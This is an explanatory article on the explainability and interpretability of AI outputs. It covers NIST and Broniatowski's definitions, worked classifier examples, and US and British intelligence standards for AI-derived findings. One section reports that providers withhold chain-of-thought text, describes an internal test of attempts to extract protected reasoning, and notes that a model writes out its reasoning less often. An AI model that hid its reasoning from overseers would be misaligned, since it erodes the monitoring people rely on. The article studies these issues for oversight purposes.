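# Explainability and interpretability of AI outputs, and the value of findings from opaque models

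## What an opaque AI system is, and when its output becomes a finding

The explainability and interpretability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system both affect how far people can rely on its outputs. Explainability here means how far one can describe how the system produced an output. Interpretability means how far a user can tell what that output means for the purpose at hand. Other authors define the two words differently, and many use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's internal workings.

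Both properties became a concern because many AI systems are opaque. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. People still use AI systems for serious decisions. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives medical diagnoses, loan applications and recommendations on jail sentences as examples.

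### What a trained model is and what it returns

Early AI programs were often easier to explain. MYCIN, a research prototype from the 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, worked from rules that people had written, and its users could ask which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems instead rely on a trained model, a large formula that turns an input, such as an invoice, into an output, such as a score.

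The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start of training these numbers are arbitrary and the outputs are useless. The training program runs the formula on many past examples, compares each output with the answer people recorded, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to that answer. After enough rounds, the formula gives good answers on the examples and, if training went well, on new cases too. No one writes down a rule for spotting a bad invoice, and any rule the formula follows is spread across the numbers.

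A language model is a model trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions.

Analysts receive several kinds of output from these models. Some are short, such as a score or a label ("approved", "spam"). Others are written texts, such as a list of themes from interview transcripts, a summary of a long document, or a research report with references. Phillips and colleagues define output more broadly, to include a system's actions, such as steering an automated car. A score plainly needs interpretation, but a research report from a language model has full sentences, headings and conclusions, so an analyst can easily mistake it for a finished analysis.

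### From an output to a finding

A finding is a conclusion that someone draws from outputs and passes on for others to rely on. Suppose a company's scoring system marks a supplier's invoice "0.82 risk", and an auditor then reports to the board that the supplier committed fraud. The score is an output and the report is a finding. The auditor has to add a good deal to the score to reach that conclusion.

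The auditor first has to know what 0.82 refers to. It may be an estimate of how likely fraud is, or it may only mean that this invoice ranks above most of the others that month, in which case some invoice would get a high score even in an honest batch. The word "risk" is also unclear. If the system learned from invoices that earlier auditors had queried, a high score means that this invoice resembles those, and auditors query invoices for typing errors and duplicate payments as well as for fraud.

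The auditor also needs some reason to think the system works on invoices like this one. Phillips and colleagues propose that an explainable system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended, and give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple. An invoice in a foreign currency may be just as unsuitable for a system trained on invoices from domestic building firms.

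The auditor also needs evidence about the invoice itself, because fraud requires an intent to deceive and no score establishes intent. The auditor would look for the purchase order and the delivery note, ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived, and give the supplier a chance to reply. How much of this is necessary depends on what the board will do next, since a second look at the file requires less evidence than a call to the police.

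Explainability and interpretability help at different points in this process. If the auditor knows what the score measures, the output is interpretable, and the auditor can describe it accurately without knowing how the system produced it. If the auditor also knows that the score rose because the supplier's bank details changed the week before, the output is explainable too, and the auditor knows where to look next. In either case, the auditor still needs the delivery note as evidence. The board may see only the word "fraud". Once the finding circulates without the score and its uncertainties, anyone who wants to check it depends on what the auditor wrote down.

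The same gap exists with written outputs, though it is harder to notice. Suppose an analyst gives a language model two hundred staff interviews and gets back the theme "distrust of management". The theme alone doesn't show how many people said this or whether others said the opposite, but the analyst makes a claim about both by reporting that the staff distrust management.

### Why users cannot follow the route

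The sociologist Jenna Burrell's influential paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three causes of opacity. One is deliberate secrecy. A company may hide its model to protect a trade secret, or because people who know how a spam or fraud filter works can evade it. Another is lack of technical skill. Few people can read code, so publishing it does little to help most of the people the system affects.

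The remaining cause is the way trained models work at a useful scale. Even an expert with all the code and every parameter may be unable to explain in human terms why a given input led to a given output. One of Burrell's examples is a neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) that recognises handwritten digits. Its units do not each detect a part of a digit, such as a horizontal bar or a closed loop, as one might expect, and its parameters mean little to a person who inspects them. That network was tiny compared with current language models, which have many billions of parameters.

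These causes have different remedies. A court can order a company to open a secret model to inspection, and a newspaper or trade union can hire someone who reads code. Neither step helps much when the cause is the model's scale. Opacity also depends on who is looking. A five-line scoring formula that a lender keeps secret is opaque to the applicant but readable to the lender.

### Reasoning text that providers withhold

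Language models have since added a further source of opacity. Many of them now generate a long stretch of working text before they answer, which most users never get to read. The model uses this text, which researchers call a chain of thought, to break the problem into steps, try approaches and drop the ones that fail. Reading it seems to offer a way round the problem of scale, because a reader can follow sentences more easily than billions of numbers.

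By default, software developers who use current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the main providers, receive the answer and no readable reasoning, according to the companies' documentation. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, but none of the companies offers a setting that returns the full text. The full text stays on the provider's servers or is transmitted in encrypted form, so that the model can continue from it later. This practice is described in Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, and Google's *Gemini thinking* and its later Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents cover the companies' models up to November 2026, and Google's pages cover the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

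Anthropic says that a different model writes the summaries, not the one that produced the answer. It also says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this without the original reasoning. Customers pay for the full reasoning text even if they see none of it. They cannot reliably get it by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because Anthropic may refuse such requests on several current models. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify itself before it can get summaries from the newest models. An analyst who works with a product built on one of these models sees at most what the product's maker chose to pass on.

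One reason for the secrecy is to prevent commercial copying, although the companies also present it as a safety matter. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the use of reasoning text among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation, and warns that people can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures.

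*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two results that OpenAI published. In an internal test of attempts to extract protected reasoning, the success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained "student" models on coding and defensive security work, and those given the exact reasoning text did better than those given summaries.

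The experiment with student models is also relevant to findings, because if the full text is better training material than the summary, the summary probably leaves out something of substance. But what helps train a copy may not be what an auditor would want to see, so the experiment does not measure how much a human reader loses. O'Shei objects to the restrictions, arguing that users need the reasoning to trace what an automated process did. In O'Shei's view, the text is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that a process is going wrong. The post gives no figures for how often that happens.

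Providers can choose to expose the whole reasoning text, as OpenAI does with its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing this text to end users, but suggests that it might be useful for interpretability research. "Interpretability" there has its other common sense, the study of what happens inside a model.

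Even full access would not reveal all of a model's reasoning. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company had not intended this. Disclosure rules cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote out, so for that part of the process both users and developers still face the problem of scale.

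### Judging explanations and judging outputs

When an output comes without reasons, people can try to supply them with a post-hoc explanation, which is an account produced afterwards by a method separate from the model's own computation. With the invoice, for example, an engineer could change one entry at a time and measure how far the score moves. Researchers have developed many such methods, but the explanations can be wrong in a way that is hard to spot.

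An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did, and plausible if it sounds right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Phillips and colleagues make a closely related distinction between an explanation that its audience understands and one that correctly reflects the system's process. Suppose the auditor reads that the score rose because the supplier's bank details had changed. This is plausible, since a change of bank details is a familiar warning sign. But if the model responded to the layout of the scanned page, the explanation is not faithful, and the auditor may spend a day investigating the wrong thing. Phillips and colleagues also note that the two aims can conflict, because a detailed account may reflect the process accurately but be of little use to most readers, while a short one that everybody understands may not fully describe the system.

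Validation means comparing a system's outputs with known right answers in the setting where people will use it. For the invoice system, the company could take its own past invoices that investigators have since cleared or confirmed as fraudulent, and count how often the system's marks agreed with the investigators. A good result would not show that any explanation of the marks was faithful. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, because a system can give a correct answer with an inaccurate account of how it got there, or the reverse. When they wrote in 2021, there were standard measures of decision accuracy, but measures of explanation accuracy were still being developed.

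Validation also needs correct answers to compare the output with. Investigators can often establish eventually whether an invoice was fraudulent. But there may be no agreed answer to check against when a system identifies the themes in two hundred interviews or writes a research report on an open question.

### Where the four views disagree

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what the auditor should do. Some argue that a finding loses value when the reasoning behind it is hidden, because the supplier cannot contest it properly and the board cannot check it. Others think that tested accuracy is enough, and that an account of how the system works adds little if validation shows it is rarely wrong on invoices like these. Advocates of readable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow in full, would replace the system. Researchers who work on post-hoc explanation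 would rather keep the opaque model and recover its reasons. Part of the disagreement is about what people owe to those they accuse or refuse, and evidence alone will not settle that. Much of the rest is factual. Recovering reasons is of little use if the explanations are plausible but not faithful to the model, or if faithful ones do not help people judge outputs. Relying on tested accuracy is only as safe as the tests, so it matters how often conclusions drawn with opaque models turn out to be wrong. The case for readable models depends heavily on how much accuracy, if any, a user loses by choosing one.

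## How explainability and interpretability differ

An auditor can know what a risk score of 0.82 measures without knowing how the system arrived at it. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) argued that this holds for machine-learning systems in general, and that designers should treat explainability and interpretability as separate requirements.

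### Mechanism and meaning

In Broniatowski's terms, an explanation describes the process or rules that a system followed to produce an output, usually in technical detail and without regard to who is asking. An interpretation describes what the output means to a person with a decision to make. An explanation is good if it matches how the system works, while an interpretation has to fit the system's purpose.

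One of his examples is a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. A driver who hears only about fuel flow may not know whether it is safe to drive home, and does not need to understand fuel flow to take the car to a garage. The mechanic needs more detail, because the repair depends on whether the engine or a sensor is faulty, and a diagnostic tool provides a code that can distinguish the two.

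His medical example is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for upper respiratory (nose and throat) infections. Antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses, so the doctor needs to know how likely a bacterial infection is. The system multiplies each symptom, such as fever, cough or swollen tonsils, by a fixed weight and combines the results into a probability. For one patient the probability is 5–10%, and the system recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests. The explanation consists only of the symptoms, the weights and the calculation.

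The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help this patient and could cause unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use promotes resistant bacteria, which can harm other people. This comes from medical knowledge and from values, such as the view that harm to others should count, rather than from the weights. A doctor can therefore accept the arithmetic and still reject the advice, and Broniatowski mentions as examples a patient unusually prone to bacterial infection and a doctor who simply decides it is better to be safe than sorry.

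The same example also shows how an interpretation can mislead. The system's message calls the chance that antibiotics would help "virtually nil", but 5–10% means between one in twenty and one in ten such patients, which a cautious doctor might call a small but real risk. Whoever wrote the message chose between those descriptions, but a reader who never sees the number cannot know that.

### Gist and exact detail

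Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and judgement, which holds that people store information in several forms at once. The verbatim form keeps the exact words or numbers. A gist keeps only the essential meaning, and people may form several gists of the same thing, some more precise than others. They form gists alongside the verbatim form rather than deriving them from it. When making a decision, they prefer the least precise form that still distinguishes their options.

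Someone who checks the rain forecast before a trip to the beach, for example, sees an exact percentage for each hour. The simplest gist is "essentially no chance of rain" or "some chance of rain", and that is usually enough to decide. If two beaches both have some chance of rain, this gist no longer helps, so the person compares which has less. The person uses exact numbers only when the coarser comparisons fail. A gist also depends on what the person knows and wants. A farmer in a drought would welcome the same chance of rain that discourages a beachgoer.

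Research on experts supports the view that people grasp detail and meaning in parallel, rather than deriving meaning from detail. If so, a user may learn a great deal about the mechanism and still not know what to do. If meaning came from detail, a sufficiently full explanation would eventually give the user the interpretation as well. In the studies that Broniatowski reviews, experts working in their own fields relied on gist more than novices did. Physicians could choose the right treatment even when their numerical estimates of the risks were wrong. Expert tennis players tended to justify their actions by the aims of the game, while novices paid more attention to the mechanics of a stroke.

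People also differ in how much detail they can use. Those who are good with percentages and fractions get more from exact figures, and some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others. In one study, users with a computer science background were more likely to consider a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability can apply to everyone, and that designers should measure both against the skills of a particular audience. For developers, explainability and interpretability may be nearly the same, because developers can often see from the mechanism what an output implies. But a developer who does not know the field where the system is used may still misjudge what the output means to its users.

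Most of this evidence comes from research on memory, reading, medical choices and risky decisions, and the data directly about the distinction between interpreting and explaining were preliminary in 2021. The theory gives good reason to expect that people use meaning and mechanism differently, but only experiments with users of AI systems can show how much either one helps. The theory also does not guarantee that a gist is correct, and people may find one such as "virtually nil" easy to use even when it is wrong.

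The two properties are also less independent than they seem in the check-engine light example. In another of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm recommends that a landlord reject an applicant. The explanation is that someone put the applicant's data into an equation and the result fell below a cut-off. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should build one. If the applicant's postcode had lowered the score instead, this advice would be plausible but would not help. The applicant can understand what a rejection means without knowing the mechanism, but needs to know something about it to work out what to change.

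### A worked example with two classifiers

Suppose 100 of a social media platform's 10,000 accounts are malicious, and the platform is choosing between two models to flag them. Model A flags 90 of the malicious accounts and 900 honest ones. Model B flags 60 of the malicious accounts and 6 honest ones. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that are flagged.

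| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Malicious accounts missed | 10 | 40 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 900 | 6 |
| Precision | 90 / 990 = 9.1% | 60 / 66 = 90.9% |
| Recall | 90 / 100 = 90% | 60 / 100 = 60% |

Now suppose the engineers publish both models' formulas, which are short enough to read. Anyone can trace how either model came to flag a given account. But the formulas don't show which model the platform should trust to delete accounts automatically, because they contain no information on how common malicious accounts are or how much harm a wrongful deletion does.

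How likely a flag is to be right depends on the share of accounts that are malicious, even when the model's formula stays the same. Model A flags 90% of malicious accounts and about 9% of honest ones. With 100 malicious accounts among 10,000, ten out of every eleven flags are wrong. If 5,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, model A would flag 4,500 malicious accounts and about 455 honest ones, so roughly ten out of every eleven flags would be right.

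Precision and recall are more informative, but the platform still has to weigh the two kinds of error. Model A would remove 30 more malicious accounts than model B and 894 more honest ones, or about 30 honest accounts for each extra malicious one. Model A is better for automatic deletion only if leaving a malicious account in place does at least about 30 times as much harm as deleting an honest one. If flagged accounts instead go to human reviewers, model A may well be preferable, since the reviewers would check 990 accounts and could find 90 of the 100 malicious ones.

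Analysts often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.17 for model A and 0.72 for model B. These scores would be the same whether a flag led to deletion or to a second look, so they cannot show which model suits which use.

Broniatowski discusses a similar moderation task and prioritises precision, because a wrongly flagged account does more harm there than a missed one. He adds that an experienced modeller would be suspicious of a perfect precision score, since a model might achieve it by correctly classifying only very few cases. A student might take the same score at face value and choose that model.

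An explanation would still help the platform. If model A's formula adds points for writing in a particular language, for instance, many of the 900 wrongful flags may fall on people who use it. The overall precision and recall figures would not show this.

### NIST's definitions and the word "why"

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". Both definitions are close to Broniatowski's, and NIST refers readers to the 2021 report. NIST was revising the framework in mid-2026, so the wording may change.

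According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST also suggests that organisations can often improve interpretability by describing why a system made a particular recommendation.

This use of "why" fits poorly with the definitions. If the board asks why an invoice scored 0.82, the natural answer is that the supplier's bank details had changed. That answer describes what moved the score, so it belongs to explainability by NIST's definition. Broniatowski also treats such an answer as an explanation in the opening part of the 2021 report, where an account of why a classifier rejected a job applicant refers to the details of the algorithm.

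NIST's wording does have a basis later in the same report, where Broniatowski pairs "how" with explanation and "why" with interpretation, using "why" to mean "for what purpose". He draws on the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who described technical systems in levels, from their physical parts up to their purpose. Moving up a level answers "why", and moving down answers "how". In a lending system, for example, a neural network runs to produce a credit score, which the lender uses to recommend loans.

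A borrower who asks why a lender refused a loan, however, wants to know what counted against the application, not what credit scores are for. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts questions about AI into "what" questions about the data, "how" questions about the model and "why" questions about individual decisions, and uses "interpretability" for all three. The borrower's is a "why" question, which in this scheme is about causes, including what change to the input would have altered the decision.

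In NIST's summary, "why" can refer to the system's purpose or to what drove a particular decision. A developer could try to satisfy the summary by explaining either, although a user may need only one of them. The longer definitions avoid this ambiguity and can be used without the summary.

### Rival definitions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, uses the two words for different ways of building models. The designers of an interpretable model restrict its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. They might require, for example, that a higher dose never lowers the predicted effect of a drug. An explainable model is a second model that someone creates afterwards to explain a black box. Rudin argues for interpretable models when the stakes are high. Broniatowski objects that readers need background knowledge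 to understand even a simple model. A patient who sees that a model gives weight to "hematocrit" may learn little without knowing that this is the proportion of red cells in the blood.

Many people in machine learning roughly reverse NIST's definitions. They use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's internal workings, as in the field of mechanistic interpretability. They use "explainability" to mean being able to account for a particular output, often to an end user.

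Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found this usage in interviews with 15 people who work on language technology, ten in industry and five at universities. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. Ten of the 15 associated interpretability with the model itself, including its internals, and ten associated explainability with the model's outputs and decisions. Seven said the words are interchangeable, including at least two of the ten who associated interpretability with the model itself. The practitioners used the terms more consistently than the researchers did. The interviews show that specialists disagree, but not how common each usage is, because the sample is small and was drawn from 94 experts contacted.

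In June 2026 the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler proposed definitions for their field that are also close to the reverse of NIST's. In their paper, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, interpretability concerns a model's structure, in particular whether people can understand or approximate how it turns inputs into outputs. Explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether people can connect it to existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity is both interpretable and explainable. Some formulas for the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen matter in which galaxies sit, are interpretable but not explainable. Cosmologists know how each parameter affects the result, but they often set the parameters to match simulations and cannot explain why the formulas have the shape they do.

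Gambhir and colleagues say that explainable models without any interpretability generally do not exist, because people must identify some component or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to known physics. If "explainable" and "interpretable" were swapped to match NIST's usage, the claim would be that nobody can tell what an output means without some grasp of the mechanism. The driver with the check-engine light would be a counterexample to that claim.

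But the physicists' terms do not match Broniatowski's as neatly. Connecting a model to physical theory is harder than knowing what an output means for a decision. Gambhir and colleagues also count some testing from outside the model as partial interpretation. In one of their examples, an opaque model stands in for an existing physical model, and physicists can test how the substitute responds to noise and where it becomes unreliable. In Broniatowski's terms, such tests would show how the substitute behaves without describing its mechanism.

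In *GFGE*, a paper on a general framework for generating explanations, Zhong (2026) divides the literature into three camps. The first treats interpretability as a precondition for explainability, arguing that a model with a transparent mechanism provides explanations by default. The second holds that explainable models are always interpretable, but that interpretable models do not always yield valid explanations. The third uses the two words interchangeably. Zhong selected the literature for relevance and did not try to cover all of it, so the paper does not show how large each camp is.

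Zhong defines both terms by what people do with information. To interpret is to make sense of something, and to explain is to construct an account that helps someone else understand it. In the invoice case, the auditor interprets the score and explains it to the board in a memo, which the board then has to interpret. An accurate explanation can therefore fail if its readers do not understand it. The definitions also leave open whether the account is faithful to the model, which requires a separate test.

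### Whether the choice of words matters

People who define the terms differently can often agree on the facts. Broniatowski and the language-technology specialists could agree that nobody can follow the invoice system's computation, but that the auditor knows what the score measures. They would disagree only about which word to use for each fact.

Karimi argues instead that the field's disputes have lasted because researchers have mostly not tried to establish the causal relationships in the systems they study. In Karimi's view, a question such as "why did the model refuse this loan?" has a right answer, which the true causal model would supply. Karimi offers a proof that such a causal model would be enough to answer the main questions about data, models and decisions. The proof assumes, among other things, that no unmeasured factor influences several of the measured ones, which is often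 hard to establish. If Karimi is right, shared definitions would help researchers understand each other but leave many of the disputes unresolved.

The words matter in practice when people write them into contracts and standards. A hospital that orders an "interpretable" system may expect outputs that its doctors can act on, but receive a short list of rules that nobody has related to treatment. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed specialists, who named ambiguous terminology as one obstacle to adopting explanation methods. Those in industry also struggled to identify what regulations such as the European Union's AI Act required of them.

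A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying what the recipient has to learn. US credit rules, which Broniatowski quotes, require a lender to disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application and to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored. A notice that said only "high risk" would not meet that requirement. An accurate list of several hundred parameters probably wouldn't either, because the applicant could not pick out the principal reasons. The lender has to know something about the mechanism and explain it in terms the applicant can use.

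The disagreement about whether interpretability and explainability can occur separately affects what people can reasonably demand of an opaque system. Under NIST's definitions, the two can occur separately, but whether they do in a given case depends on the user and what that person needs to decide, so each case below specifies a user.

| Properties | Case | What the user can and cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
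| Both explainable and interpretable | A doctor uses the antibiotic formula and knows its weights | The doctor can follow the calculation and knows what a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection means for treatment. |
| Explainable only | A moderator has model A's full formula but no figures on how common malicious accounts are | The moderator can trace every flag but cannot tell whether most flags are right. |
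| Interpretable only | A forecaster uses a hurricane track from an opaque model with a record of past errors | The forecaster knows what the track implies for the coast and how far to rely on it, but cannot follow how the model produced it. |
| Interpretable only | A mathematician reads a theorem that an AI system proved and a proof-checking program verified | The mathematician knows what the theorem states and that the proof is correct, but cannot describe how the system found it. |
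| Neither | An auditor receives a score of 0.82 from a vendor that keeps both the model and the meaning of the scale secret | The auditor cannot tell how the system produced the score, or whether it is a probability or a ranking. |

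## The view that findings lose value when the reasoning is hidden

Many professional analysts would say that a finding includes the reasoning behind its conclusion. On this view, an auditor who can tell the board only that a system scored an invoice 0.82 has delivered less than one who can lay out the evidence, even if both are right about the supplier. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) applies this view to intelligence work. McMahon, a senior US government analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, holds that analysts who use an AI tool need "an ability to understand and explain how results were achieved". McMahon expects that without this ability, people will distrust such tools and eventually stop using them.

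### Five losses

The complaint about hidden reasoning covers several different losses, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reader who cannot follow a finding step by step cannot locate a mistake in it. Suppose a language model's research report predicts 9,000 passengers a day for a new bus route. If the report includes its working, a transport planner may notice that the model counted every return trip as two passengers, and halve the figure. If the report gives only the figure, the planner can only accept or reject it.

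Hidden reasoning also makes it hard to know when a finding will stop holding. Suppose a grain trader uses a model that predicts harvests from satellite images. If the trader knows that the model relies on how green the fields look in June, they will know to ignore it in a year with a severe frost in July. Otherwise, they may trust the prediction and lose money. The problem is common, because conditions change after training. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study of intelligence work, cites research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from the data they had learned from. Regular testing would reveal the decline, but only after it had begun.

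A third loss is that analysts cannot tell how much a finding adds to the evidence they already have. Suppose they put the chance that a militia will attack a border post at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. An informant then reports that an attack is coming. The analysts judge such a report three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not, so the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. Next, an AI system with an equally good record also warns of an attack. If the system used separate evidence, the odds triple again to 3 to 1, or 75%. If it only read the informant's report, its warning adds nothing and the chance is still 50%. Analysts who do not know what the system used cannot tell which figure is right.

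A finding without reasons may also fail to show what to change. A maintenance team that learns a pump will fail within a week can order a new one, but doesn't know whether replacing the bearing or running the pump more slowly would prevent the failure. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) makes a similar distinction for intelligence, where predictions help people prepare for events, but people need to know the causes before they can strengthen or weaken what is happening.

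Finally, the people a finding affects may have no way to contest it. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because its model counted a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant can prove the mistake if told that existing debts were the reason, but has nothing specific to dispute if told only that the score was too low. Unlike the trader, the applicant never chose to rely on the model. Even if the model is usually accurate, an applicant may be one of the few it gets wrong and have no way to show it.

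### What US directives require of analysts

McMahon traces US intelligence agencies' formal standards of reasoning to a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and to a law Congress passed in 2004. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the standards in numbered directives. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and its present version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments. It contains nine "tradecraft standards". The four most relevant to hidden reasoning require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish assumptions from evidence, and assess alternative explanations.

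The rules on uncertainty assign a range to each phrase for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with one old report about a possible coup might also put the chance of a coup at 50%, but with low confidence. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

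An opaque score is hard to express in this scheme. An analyst who took a score of 0.82 for a probability would write "very likely", which would be wrong if the score were only a ranking. Even if the score were a probability, the analyst would need to know something about the data and the system's record before stating any confidence in it.

ICD 203 requires analysts to state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it, explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds. The grain trader lacks this information. The standard on alternatives requires analysts to identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects.

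ODNI's companion directive ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgement in a report depends on a source. The endnote must have enough detail for a reader to find and retrieve the source. Analysts must cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. They also describe what affects each source's quality, such as its age, possible bias or the chance of deliberate deception. The directive strongly encourages a further statement on the sources as a whole, explaining which matter most and where they support or contradict each other. With such a statement, the analysts at the border post could tell whether they had two warnings or one.

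Neither directive mentions AI or requires analysts to describe what happened in their heads. An analyst may begin with a hunch, as long as the finished report contains an argument that the evidence supports and others can check.

### Which standards an AI tool could meet

McMahon works out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards: separating evidence from assumptions and judgements, and analysing alternatives. The running example is a surveillance team's report that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A tool that summarised this as "drove evasively" would have mixed an interpretation into the facts.

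| What the tool must do | What this means for the surveillance report |
|---|---|
| Cite its source documents | The analyst can open the team's report and reproduce the finding. |
| Show what comes directly from them | The tool quotes the team's exact words. |
| Describe without interpreting, unless asked | The tool lists the manoeuvres and does not call them evasive. |
| Give the basis for any interpretation | The tool cites a source on how people drive when they try to detect or avoid surveillance. |
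| Stay consistent and accept new facts | The tool revises its reading if a later report shows that someone else was driving. |

To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool would also have to give another plausible explanation, such as that the driver was lost, and show why the evidence for it is weaker.

McMahon sets out requirements but reports no tests of a real tool, and concludes only that AI tools may well be able to meet them. The paper is still informative because every requirement in the table concerns the text that the tool returns, so a model could satisfy all of them even if nobody can follow how it works.

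A tool might still list plausible assumptions that played no part in its answer. The analyst can check whether the cited evidence and listed assumptions support the judgement, but cannot tell whether something the tool left out, such as the suspect's nationality, also influenced it. McMahon wants AI tools to follow the principles that Phillips and colleagues wrote for NIST, which call for faithful explanations, although ICD 203 does not require these of human analysts.

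McMahon is also concerned about who owns the analysis, since it may become hard to separate what a tool suggested from what the analyst thinks. The paper cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. McMahon proposes new wording for ICD 203 that would require analysts to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

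### How senior officials reacted to AI-derived intelligence

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues, who work with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated election threat, using outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classification system.

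All the officials were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models whose reasoning people cannot follow. They wanted other evidence that people could follow, and examined the AI outputs much more closely than they usually examined other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish its cause. They considered its outputs a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action. One participant knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

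These reactions show that hidden reasoning can make a finding less valuable to the people who have to act on it, but not how much of the officials' discomfort came from opacity. The exercise used one imaginary system, so it could not test whether a readable model would have reassured them. The participants also knew that researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues think officials may ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar, which suggests that some of the unease came from AI being new.

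Their interviews also produced a counterargument. British standards require intelligence assessments to be comprehensive as well as auditable. If an AI system can find patterns in more data than analysts could ever read, refusing to use it may breach the requirement to be comprehensive. An agency may have to accept some loss of auditability to see the evidence at all.

The remedy Hughes and colleagues propose would not give every reader the full reasoning. Analysts would receive technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduce them to the model's accuracy and past consistency. They would combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence, which would inform the standard wording on uncertainty. In most cases the final reader would learn only that AI had played a part, with technical details available on request. This makes sense if the value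 of a finding depends on someone competent and accountable having examined the reasoning. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks the decision-maker needs to see the reasoning personally.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 17 January 2025, the US agencies have had a directive specifically on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505. Where relevant, they must design and deploy AI so that staff can comply with ICD 203 and ICD 206. Staff remain accountable for any analysis they derive from AI, and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must audit their systems and, as far as practicable, keep data traceable from input to output. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. Most of the directive does not cover free public AI tools that agencies use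 unmodified.

The text focuses on records, audits and responsibility, with little on how a model works internally. It includes a right to reject a finding, which is close to what McMahon wanted, but an analyst needs grounds to use that right. The audits and the data trail provide some grounds. For example, they would show that a system had read the informant's report, but not how much weight the system gave it.

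ODNI has also tightened its citation rules. According to Federal News Network, a newer standard sets out how agencies should cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists this standard under ICD 206 and still lists ICD 203. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards should also cover the data given to an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing the model.

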